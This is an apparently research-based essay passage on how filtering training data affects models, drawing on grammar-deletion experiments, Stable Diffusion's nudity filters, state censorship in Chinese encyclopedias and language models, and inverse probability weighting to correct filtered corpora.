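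The model had filled the gap with what it had learned about ordinary positions. It had still processed the moves played in reply to check during training, so it most resembles the medical model that processed medical tokens without learning to predict them. That model was also no better at refusing. The experiment did not test recognition, so the model may have detected that the position was unusual and still played as if it were normal.

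The second half of the argument, about toxicity, has weaker support. If toxicity is hard to recognise because it can be expressed in familiar words, filtering should lower scores most on tests of veiled abuse. Toxigen focuses on hateful statements that avoid slurs, yet Longpre and colleagues found that filtering hardly affected performance on it. This may be because Perspective API also misses a lot of veiled abuse, and so left many examples in the kept corpus.

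The medical and toxicity tests also require different kinds of distinction. Separating medical text from everything else mostly involves telling subjects apart, but Toxigen contains both toxic and harmless statements about the same groups of people. The closest medical equivalent is separating neurology from infectious disease, and token-level filtering did make models worse at that. The effect of filtering may therefore depend on whether a task involves telling the deleted category from other text or making distinctions within it, for topics and attributes alike.

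The studies disagree less about recognition than they seem to. The loss was under 2% at all but the strictest threshold in the 2023 study, about one percentage point in the 4chan experiment, and slight for medicine. The larger differences appeared when researchers tried to steer the models or teach them to refuse.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), a study of image models, may help explain this. It found that models could tell concepts apart after training on fairly limited data, but that the directions representing those concepts became well separated only with much more varied data. A language model might similarly need only a few toxic examples to recognise toxicity, but many more before anyone can adjust toxicity without also changing related concepts.

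### A rival explanation

EleutherAI's researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but works less well for behavioral tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on particular facts. They tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes.

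The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that filtering has also failed to produce durable safeguards for niche scientific topics. EleutherAI's explanation doesn't easily account for these failures, since such topics are also knowledge. Vocabulary might explain them better, because a niche topic shares most of its words with the wider field and so resembles an attribute.

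These explanations mostly address whether filtering prevents a model from doing something, rather than whether the model can still recognise it.

*Alignment Pretraining* connects its results to the findings on toxic data. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behavior more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones. This suggests that deletion alone is a weak way to shape behavior. It supports adding good examples, but doesn't show that keeping bad ones helps.

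A fairer test would remove a topic and an attribute from the same corpus by the same method. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) suppresses individual toxic tokens during training, and reduced toxic output by up to ten times. Researchers could use this method to train one model with toxic tokens suppressed and another with medical tokens suppressed. They could then test whether each model can pick out its missing category from unrelated text, and ask it to compare passages on the same subject, such as a respectful and an abusive remark about one religion, or safe and dangerous advice about one drug.

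If the result depends on whether the missing category is a topic or an attribute, only the medical model should find its missing category easily in unrelated text. If both models find theirs easily in unrelated text but struggle with the matched passages, the problem is making distinctions within the deleted category.

Weapons filters would probably run into both problems. Anthrax has a distinctive vocabulary, so a filtered model might easily detect that a question concerns a subject mostly missing from its training data. But instructions for growing bacteria for a vaccine share many words with instructions for growing them for a weapon. A model trained to refuse unfamiliar questions could also refuse to help vaccine researchers.

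## Deleting a grammatical construction: how models fill a gap from related examples

Weapons knowledge and toxic language are hard to define, so researchers who delete them can't be sure what the filter removed or what the model should have lost. Grammatical constructions are easier to work with because linguists can define them precisely. They can delete nearly every sentence that contains a construction, train a new model on the rest, and test whether that model still prefers correct uses of the construction to incorrect ones. If it does, it must have learned that preference from something else in the text.

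These experiments address an old puzzle in linguistics about how children learn to use kinds of sentences they have rarely or never heard. Linguists call sentences that contain the construction *direct evidence*, and related sentences that could help a learner work it out *indirect evidence*. In missing-data terms, the experiments test whether a model imputes the construction, filling the gap from similar sentences left in the training data. Nobody programs the model to do this, so any imputation happens implicitly during ordinary training.

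### Filtered-corpus training

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They took about 83 million words of Wikipedia and made 15 filters, each for a different grammatical phenomenon. One removed passives, for example, and others removed words such as "ever" and "anymore", which normally need a negative nearby. They then used the filtered text to train transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design.

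The tests used minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Both kinds of network did surprisingly well, and deleting a construction from the training data usually lowered accuracy only modestly.

A few of the filters were narrower than they sound. The passive filter, for example, removed only passives that contained words from the test, so the model could still learn the construction from other verbs.

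### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied a single odd English construction, as in "a beautiful five days in Texas". Normally, "a" goes with a singular noun and the adjective follows the number. The construction appeared 2,448 times in a corpus of 100 million words, in about 0.02% of its sentences and utterances.

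For each test phrase, the model had to score the correct version higher than each of four corrupted ones, such as "a five beautiful days" or the same phrase without "a". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained without any of the 2,448 examples of the construction.

To test whether a model can pick up any word order this easily, Misra and Mahowald replaced the real examples with an invented order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on the invented order scored only 37% on it, though they had seen it many times, and about 43% on the real construction, which they had never seen. The rest of English apparently helps models learn the real order but not the invented one.

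The researchers also estimated that their search could have missed at most 300 examples. To test how much that many could teach a model, they added 300 phrases with an invented word order to the training data and found almost no effect.

They then deleted possible sources of the knowledge too, replacing the deleted text with other text so that every model trained on the same amount. Some sentences treat a plural amount as a single thing, as in "a few days is all we need". Removing sentences like these made the unseen phrases about 36.5% less likely on average, while removing a much larger number of random sentences had little effect. A more superficial pattern also mattered. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and removing that imbalance also hurt performance.

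Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, even though they look like the closest relatives of the deleted construction. A developer could easily guess wrong about which harmless text would restore a deleted category.

The models also filled in some fine detail. People accept "a beautiful five days" but reject "a blue five pencils", and models that had never seen the construction showed a similar preference.

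Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested transformers on four constructions that linguists have long considered hard to learn from examples. The training corpora were mostly transcribed speech and about the size of a young child's experience of language. Transformers trained on 10 million words, with all direct evidence of the constructions removed, scored between 53% and 78% on the four, where guessing would score 50%.

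Transformers trained on 50 million words averaged 69% accuracy without direct evidence and 67% with it. Direct evidence made up under 0.3% of the sentences even when it was included, so the small difference is less striking than it looks. On one of the four constructions, yes/no questions, the models barely beat guessing with or without direct evidence.

### Tracing the evidence

Misra and Mahowald could delete only the possible sources they had thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for sources automatically with *influence functions*. These estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training sentence counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model for each sentence.

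Dai and colleagues used Patil and colleagues' corpus and 15 phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked every training sentence by its influence on the minimal pairs, set aside the direct evidence, and took the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then deleted those sentences and retrained the models. For all 15 phenomena in all five sets of models, accuracy fell further than when they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points.

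The influential sentences tended to share grammatical structure with the phenomenon. They met parts of the filter's structural definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences, but shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test. In one test, "themselves" had to refer to the right noun in a sentence with a clause in the middle of its subject. One influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has no such clause but has the same link between subject and pronoun.

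Each phenomenon also relied mostly on its own indirect evidence. Deleting that evidence lowered accuracy on the phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting the evidence for a different phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3.

The experiment is good evidence that models learn a construction partly from sentences that a filter for that construction would never remove. It doesn't quite show what fills a gap, because the direct evidence for the construction stayed in the corpus. The losses also tended to be largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

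### When the gap stays open

The most important challenge to these results comes from a larger experiment in *Under the Influence* (2026). Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and deleted four kinds of grammatical sentence from the training data. The table gives accuracy on minimal pairs at the largest size.

| Deleted construction | Example | Full corpus | Filtered corpus |
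|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Questions with "which" or "who" | Which girls ran? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| "There are" with a quantity | There are few cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |

Three of the four fell to about chance or below. The researchers suspect the fourth survived because their filter missed some examples and because the construction is easy to learn.

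This differs from the earlier work partly because Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately picked constructions that seemed to depend on particular words, such as "himself", or on rare sentence types. Other sentences offer little help in learning such constructions.

Scale may be another reason. When they trained on only 130 million tokens, closer to the size of the earlier experiments, filtering lowered scores by 3 to 15 points. But at that size even the unfiltered model did worse than guessing on two of the constructions, so filtering couldn't lower its scores on those much further. This may also explain some of the small losses in other small experiments.

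The result in the second row of the table also depends on how the test is scored. Adding up the words' log-probabilities favours shorter sentences, and here the correct sentence is the longer one. When the researchers divided the total by sentence length, the score fell only from 99% to 91%, but they think this method lets the filtered model pass for the wrong reason. They also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

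*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) reports another negative result, using the reverse method of adding invented words to the training data. Models learned how to use a new word from sentences with the same structure as the test sentences, but failed when the same information came in sentences with a different structure. Implicit imputation therefore seems to work for some gaps and not others, and we can't yet predict which from the experiments.

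### When neighbours fill the gap wrongly

A statistician who imputes missing incomes assumes that people who withheld theirs resemble those who didn't. Implicit imputation relies on a similar assumption, that the deleted category follows the same patterns as its neighbours. This is mostly true of "a beautiful five days" but not of some other constructions.

English speakers say both "Dad boiled some water" and "Dad made the water boil", but they say "Mom made the baby laugh" and not "Mom laughed the baby". Many linguists think that children learn this from hearing the longer form where the shorter one would have expressed the same thing, with each such sentence counting as evidence against the shorter form.

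Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) tested this idea in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, using models trained on conversations between children and their caregivers. For each of six verbs, they deleted either the "made the baby laugh" sentences or the same number of other sentences with that verb. If the linguists' account applied to these models, deleting the "made the baby laugh" sentences should have removed evidence against "Mom laughed the baby" and made it more likely, but it generally became less likely.

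The models apparently treated the two forms as similar, probably because verbs like "boil" allow both. The related construction thus made the wrong form more plausible, although the models trained on the full corpus still preferred the correct form overall. Deleting sentences with the related construction for all verbs at once had a weak effect in the direction linguists would expect.

Yang and colleagues found a clearer failure with "wanna". English allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?". Transformers trained on the filtered speech-heavy corpora got 78% of such pairs right with 10 million words and 85% with 50 million. Transformers trained on Wikipedia got 26% and 51%.

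Wikipedia's writers hardly ever use "wanna", so the word was rare there without any filter deleting it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models trained on Wikipedia relied on which question words usually go with which verbs. That would explain how a model can do worse than guessing, because it followed a pattern that gave the wrong answer. The medical model that described a cold as a low temperature may have failed in much the same way.

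### From grammar to facts

Gaps in grammar are probably easier for a model to fill from related examples, because grammar consists of patterns that recur across millions of sentences. Many facts are more arbitrary. Someone who knows every other capital in Europe can't infer from them that Poland's is Warsaw.

Even within language, meaning may be harder to fill in than form. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that small models generalised to the form of the rare construction "let alone" but not to its meaning. Such a model could accept "he can't walk, let alone run" as good English without having learned that running is harder than walking.

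Sindlinger and colleagues also tried deleting facts. They started with 3,221 facts that had reasonable support in Wikipedia and found which ones a model trained on it had learned. For each learned fact, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both of its parts, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was very common.

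Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but many individual answers changed. The original model got about 660 facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong. The totals imply that the filtered model also got about 160 facts right that the original had got wrong. In one case, deleting "Warsaw" removed a plausible wrong answer to other questions about capitals, so the filtered model correctly chose Prague for the Czech Republic.

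The model still answered correctly on about 400 of the 660 deleted facts, but it may not have worked them out. It chose from a list of candidates, where a weak hint, such as how common a name is, can be enough. When the researchers traced the original model's correct answers, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. The search for names may also have missed some sentences.

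Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, reached a similar result with a different method. They changed the documents in one stretch of a model's training and reran it. Separating the two parts of a fact, so that no document mentioned both, only partly stopped the model from learning it. The model had already trained on earlier data, which could explain some of its remaining knowledge of the fact.

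These studies tentatively suggest that when a safety filter deletes a category, a model should recover general methods most easily, because harmless text uses the same methods. A model that has read a lot about growing bacteria for vaccines could probably infer much of how to grow other bacteria. Arbitrary details, such as an exact quantity or the name of a particular strain, should mostly stay missing. EleutherAI's strongly filtered model did no better than guessing on the stricter test of hazardous biology, which suggests that related text doesn't restore everything. But that model and the ones in the grammar experiments are tiny by current standards, and a larger model might infer more.

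A filtered model may also answer questions about the part it can't recover by following whatever pattern the related examples suggest, whether or not that pattern applies. A developer might not mind if this produces a useless weapon recipe, but a wrong answer about treating anthrax in cattle could do harm. Tests of a filtered model should therefore record which wrong answers it gives as well as how many, since a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer has probably filled the gap with a particular pattern. A developer who deletes text without replacing it doesn't choose what fills the gap, which is one argument for replacing deleted text deliberately.

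## Released systems: image generators without nudity and text models built on censored encyclopedias

The grammar experiments could isolate the effect of a deletion because researchers also trained a model on the full text. Companies hardly ever release a matching pair, but Stability AI changed a filter between two versions of its image generator, and some language models learn from government-censored text. Researchers can treat such cases as *natural experiments*, comparisons that nobody set up as a test. They show what happened in systems that people used, but the filter was rarely the only thing that changed.

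### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that anyone can download. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained version 2.0 from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned web images. It first removed pornographic material using a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be unsafe, with a threshold of 0.1. If we read the score as a probability, the filter deleted even pictures with an 85% chance of being harmless.

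Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the reason was child protection, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He argued that an open model can't contain both children and sexual images, presumably because users could combine them.

Stability AI soon acknowledged, in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It also reported that the new dataset had greatly improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. This is roughly what the formula for keep probabilities predicts. The company gave no figures, and it doesn't seem to have published a before-and-after count like the one OpenAI made for DALL·E 2.

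For version 2.1, released a few weeks later, Stability AI loosened the filter. The threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, so the filter deleted only images that the classifier rated as almost certainly adult. Stability AI said that the new setting still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes, and that the model drew better anatomy and hands.

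Several other things changed between versions:

| | Version 1 to 2.0 | Version 2.0 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Strict filter for sexual content | Much looser threshold |
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP replaced by OpenCLIP | Same |
| Training | New model trained from scratch | 220,000 extra steps for the base model |

Replacing the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the picture, also led to complaints. Users noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular game artist, no longer worked, and some suspected that Stability AI had deleted artists' work. Mostaque denied this and blamed the new encoder. According to The Decoder, he said that OpenAI's training data had included many artists and celebrities, while LAION's did not.

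If that is right, users had noticed a real loss but blamed the wrong cause. The same could be true of some complaints about how version 2.0 depicted people, although there the company itself blamed the filter.

The step from 2.0 to 2.1 is more informative because the encoder stayed the same. The main remaining problem is the extra training, which added about 16% to the base model's 1.4 million steps and could have improved anatomy by itself. Stability AI trained the higher-resolution version for 55,000 more steps under the old filter and then 155,000 under the new one. Comparing the model just before and after that switch would have been an imperfect test, but it would have shown whether its images of people started to improve faster. The company doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

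I think the filter probably made people harder to generate. Stability AI could inspect the data, the problem appeared under the strict filter, and it reportedly eased under the looser one. But the company was also promoting a new release, and it didn't say in its statement how much of the improvement came from loosening the filter.

### The bodies in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Users quickly found that it often drew deformed bodies, PetaPixel reported in *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024). They shared pictures of people with three legs, or with arms that merged into their legs. The best-known failures showed women lying on grass.

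Many users blamed Stable Diffusion 3's poor images of people on a filter for sexual content. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* described this explanation as online speculation, but plausible, because researchers at AssemblyAI had linked version 2.0's weakness with people to its filter. This is an argument by analogy, since the AssemblyAI evidence concerns a different model.

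In the Hugging Face forum discussion *Girl lying on the grass*, DIOcheng reported that an earlier model, SDXL, could draw a girl lying on grass but the new one could not. Another user found the new model excellent at non-human objects. This pattern suggests that filtering may be the cause, since a filter for sexual images might well remove pictures of women lying down at a higher rate than other pictures of women or of people lying down.

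There are other possible explanations. Most photographs show people upright, so any model might draw people less accurately when they are lying down. The two models also differ in more than their data. A fairer test would compare images of women, men and dogs, both standing and lying down. If the filter were responsible, lying down should worsen the images of women most, whereas a model that was bad at the pose should draw all three worse.

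Stability AI said its initial tests had shown Stable Diffusion 3 beating SDXL on overall quality, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*. When it announced version 3.5 that October, with a picture of a woman lying on grass, it conceded that the earlier release "didn't fully meet our standards". The company didn't name a cause in the passage quoted in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024). It is still reasonable to suspect the filter, but nobody seems to have published evidence that it was responsible.

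### A controlled experiment with unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison that the Stable Diffusion releases could not provide. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on sets of images that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe pictures. A classifier had flagged 96,000 of their 7.94 million images (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers removed all of these for one model and added duplicates of them for others.

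Each model then produced 10,000 images from 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier labeled unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training images | Prompts seeking unsafe content | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.2% | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 1.0 |
| 9.6% | 29.2 | 0.5 |

Filtering therefore reduced unsafe output only when someone was trying to get it. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Placing the same 96,000 unsafe images in a set of one million instead of eight million raised unsafe output across all prompts from 20.6% to 26.2%. This fits the idea that a generative model learns the frequencies in its data.

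The model trained with no flagged images still produced unsafe ones for 18.3% of the prompts that sought them. To check whether the classifier had missed some unsafe training images, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on images that four different classifiers all considered safe. Across all prompts, 13.6% of its output was unsafe, compared with 16.6% for the first model. They suspect that the generator can combine parts of safe pictures into unsafe ones, much as language models filled a grammatical gap from related sentences. The result gives some support to Mostaque's worry about models combining children with sexual content, though the researchers did not test that combination and used no illegal material.

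Image models seem to compensate for some missing categories better than others. Nudity and sexual content in the output depended most consistently on the share of unsafe images in the training data. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but raising the total unsafe share from 0% to 9.6% increased output in that category by less than one percentage point, perhaps because the model had learned what weapons look like from harmless pictures.

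### Did filtering make ordinary people harder to draw?

Friedrich and colleagues found almost no loss of quality from filtering. They generated 30,000 images from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compared them statistically with the real photographs. The filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9, where lower is better. Measures of how well the images matched their captions and how much people would like them also barely changed.

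But they did not measure images of people separately. Many COCO images contain people, so a severe loss would probably have affected the average, but a modest one might not have.

The experiment's filter was also much narrower than Stability AI's appears to have been. About 40,000 of the deleted images, or half a percent of the collection, contained nudity or sexual content. Most of the training images also came from other image generators, whose developers had already chosen what to train on. The results are good evidence that a narrow filter can do little harm to a model, but they don't contradict Stability AI's account of a broad filter.

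The model trained on images that all four classifiers approved would make a better test. Its dataset excluded another 14.7% of the images, nearly all because of one unusually strict classifier. The researchers reported how often this model produced unsafe images, but not the quality of its ordinary ones. They say they released all their trained models for research, so someone else could prompt this one for images of swimmers, dancers and people lying on grass.

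Their results also suggest caution about Stable Diffusion 2.1, because further training can change a generator considerably without adding back any deleted material. When the researchers trained the filtered model a little further on about 3,000 attractive and entirely safe pictures, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

### What a censored encyclopedia teaches a model

State censorship offers a similar natural experiment in text. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia that reviews edits before publishing them. Baidu Baike had no pages for several prominent activists or for the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square. Its rules allowed only government media as sources on sensitive subjects.

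Yang and Roberts used *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. Another team had trained one set of embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. Yang and Roberts measured whether political words were closer to positive or negative words in each set. They used two lists of positive and negative words, one based on official propaganda, which contrasts stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, and one of general praise and criticism.

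The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means that the concept looked worse in Baidu Baike.

| Concept | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | +0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Protest and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Communist Party | +1.05 | +1.39 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | +0.50 |

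An effect of 0.5 is conventionally considered medium and 0.8 large. The results for democracy and the Communist Party are fairly consistent, but those for freedom and protest depend on which words the researchers used.

The last row is the most interesting for the missing-data account because dissidents are among the main subjects censors delete, yet the two lists gave opposite results. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike had too little text about these people to form stable associations. Wikipedia had more pages than Baidu Baike linking to 12 of the 18 people they studied, although Baidu Baike was 16 times larger. The clearest distortion may therefore appear in related concepts, which censors leave in the text but surrounded by different words.

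The researchers could compare only words that appeared in both sets of embeddings, so they had to drop six. The analysis would also exclude any word that censorship had removed completely.

To test whether these differences mattered in use, the researchers trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was nearly identical, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best design. But the Baidu Baike versions tended to rate headlines about freedom and protest more negatively, and headlines about people the Party admires more positively. One labelled as negative a headline saying that Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy.

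Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of censorship from those of other differences between the encyclopedias, such as their contributors and size. Censorship also affected Wikipedia, because China's blocking of the site discouraged people from contributing, including some outside the mainland.

### How censorship resembles safety filtering, and how it differs

Censorship and safety filtering are statistically much the same, because the formula for the probability of keeping a page doesn't depend on whether the deleted pages described nerve agents or protests.

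Ball and Hackemann argue that methods for making AI safe are also useful to censors, and cite a 2024 newspaper report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and build lists of forbidden keywords. They call filtering misuse only when it violates human rights, such as access to information, or serves a powerful few while harming users.

This difference in purpose changes what counts as a failure. A developer who filters out weapons knowledge wants the model to retain veterinary knowledge, so any damage to it is a failure. A government that deletes descriptions of protests may welcome distortion in related concepts, such as more negative associations with "democracy".

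Censorship is also harder to audit than a developer's filter. A developer can keep the documents that its filter deletes, but much of what censorship prevents is text that people are too afraid to write, so no one has an unfiltered copy to compare against. Yang and Roberts point out that it isn't clear what an unbiased corpus would look like on such subjects.

Governments also add their own text. Suppose a corpus contains 50 favourable and 50 critical documents about a leader. A censor could delete 25 of the critical ones, or a propaganda office could publish 50 more favourable ones. Either way, favourable documents would outnumber critical ones by two to one, but deletion would also leave a model with half as much criticism to learn from.

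### Censored text in newer language models

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open training corpus closely matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the figure was as high as 24%. In languages with less text online, state media can make up a large part of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts its share of Uyghur web data at up to 17.8%.

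Waight and colleagues then trained an existing open model further on government-scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects in the same direction.

This is better evidence of cause than the encyclopedia comparison, but it tests the effect of adding propaganda rather than deleting criticism. The researchers also audited commercial models in 2023 and 2024 and found that GPT-3.5 tended to answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases substantially more often, so the material has not disappeared from training data.

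Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, looked directly for missing information by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the others refused less than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

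That answer resembles the medical model's claim that a cold is a low temperature. The model may have been trained on almost no text about Liu and generated something plausible instead. But language models invent facts for many reasons, and a company may also have trained this one to avoid the subject.

The refusals probably stem more from company policy than from gaps in the data. If missing Chinese text were the main cause, models should refuse far less often in English. They refused only somewhat less often, and this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. Pan and Xu stress that their study can't establish what caused either difference.

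### Getting more from an uncontrolled comparison

Pan and Xu's most useful choice was to include 30 less sensitive questions. If Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should have done badly on these too, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on them. Researchers could test Stable Diffusion in the same way by asking versions 2.0 and 2.1 for images of both people and buildings, and having judges rate the images without knowing which version made each one. Extra training should improve both kinds of image, while a looser filter should mainly improve images of people.

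Even then, some other change might have affected people in particular. Friedrich and colleagues faced this difficulty when they tested 17 image generators released since 2022. Unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year, while nudity stayed flat. Companies may filter nudity more than other unsafe content, but newer models are also more realistic, which can itself raise the measured rate of unsafe output. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations without knowing what each company did.

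User complaints are also a poor guide to how common a problem is, because people share the deformed pictures and not the ordinary ones, and they can report only what they notice. Almost anyone can see that a woman in a picture has three legs, but few people would notice if a chatbot associated pathogens a little more with farming and a little less with laboratories.

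## Reweighting the data that were kept

A developer who finds that a filter has skewed the kept corpus can try to correct the skew without adding text, much as the statistician in the survey example counted older respondents twice. The general method, *inverse probability weighting*, weights each remaining item by one divided by the probability that the filter would keep it.

Applied to the "pathogen" documents, it gives these weights:

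| Topic | Documents kept | Keep probability | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak control | 360 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 400 |
| Laboratory methods | 60 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 300 |
| Farming | 285 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 300 |

The weighted totals equal the numbers before filtering, so the shares return to 40%, 30% and 30%. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial*, a medical paper that uses the method, describes the result as a "pseudo-population" in which no data are missing.

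During training, the developer multiplies the loss on each document by that document's weight. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss, so a document with a weight of 5 has about five times the usual influence. Filtering is an extreme kind of weighting, as *DataFlex* (2026) notes, because deleted documents have a weight of zero and kept documents have a weight of one.

### What the weights cost

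Weighting restores the original proportions but not the lost information. The 60 laboratory documents count as 300, but the model still has only 60 to learn from, and a mistake in any of them now has five times the influence.

Statisticians summarise this cost as the *effective sample size*, which is the number of equally weighted items that would give an equally precise average:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

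For the "pathogen" documents, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,260, so the 705 kept documents give about as much statistical information as 442 equally weighted ones. Most of this loss comes from the laboratory documents, which make up 9% of the kept documents but two-thirds of the sum of squares.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show that its derivation depends on many approximations. The formula also ignores which quantity the weighted data will be used to estimate, as *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) points out. For example, someone estimating how often laboratory documents mention vaccines would have 60 documents' worth of information, with or without weights.

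Real data can lose more than this. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, researchers had measurements of a heart marker for only some cases and weighted those to represent the rest. The 4,608 measured cases carried only as much information as 1,363, and the largest weight was about 36. Weighting raised the estimated rate of positive results from 8.0% to 11.1%. Capping the most extreme weights lowered the estimate to 8.6%, which removed most of the correction.

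A cap has the same effect on the "pathogen" documents. If no document can count more than twice, the effective sample size rises from 442 to about 672, but laboratory methods recover to only 15% of the total, half their original share. Simulations in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* suggest capping only the most extreme weights, because stricter caps usually add bias.

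### Where no weight exists

The method fails when a filter deletes every document of some kind. The weight would be one divided by zero, and no document would be left to apply it to. Medical researchers face the same problem when every patient of a certain type drops out of a trial. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* explains that no similar patients remain to reweight, and that enlarging the trial doesn't help.

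A strict threshold creates this problem for every deleted document and gives every kept document a weight of one, so reweighting changes nothing. The weights in the "pathogen" example differ from one only because we grouped the documents by topic and used each group's average keep probability.

Grouping by topic has the same weakness as refilling the gap with approved documents. If the 60 surviving laboratory documents describe school experiments, weighting gives the model the equivalent of 300 documents on school experiments and still no professional virology.

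Weighting by a broad grouping can leave most of the bias in place. For example, researchers often measure whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, but only on problems the model got right. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) also includes results for the problems the model got wrong, which made it possible to check whether weighting corrected the resulting bias. Weights based on the number of steps in each problem removed only 23% of the error, and a more flexible version removed 34%. The number of steps evidently explained only part of the difference between the two sets of problems.

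Narrower topics would make the kept documents better substitutes for the deleted ones, but more topics would have no kept documents. The developer could then reweight only the topics that have some. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that restricting an analysis this way changes the question it answers. Here, it would leave the worst-affected topics uncorrected. The developer can at least list those topics, because it knows which ones have a keep probability close to zero.

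### How OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's training images

The clearest precedent for reweighting after a safety filter is OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2, an image generator. In a 2022 post, OpenAI described filtering violent and sexual images out of a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. To build the classifiers for this filtering, it started with a few hundred labelled examples for each category, then had people label images that were difficult to classify.

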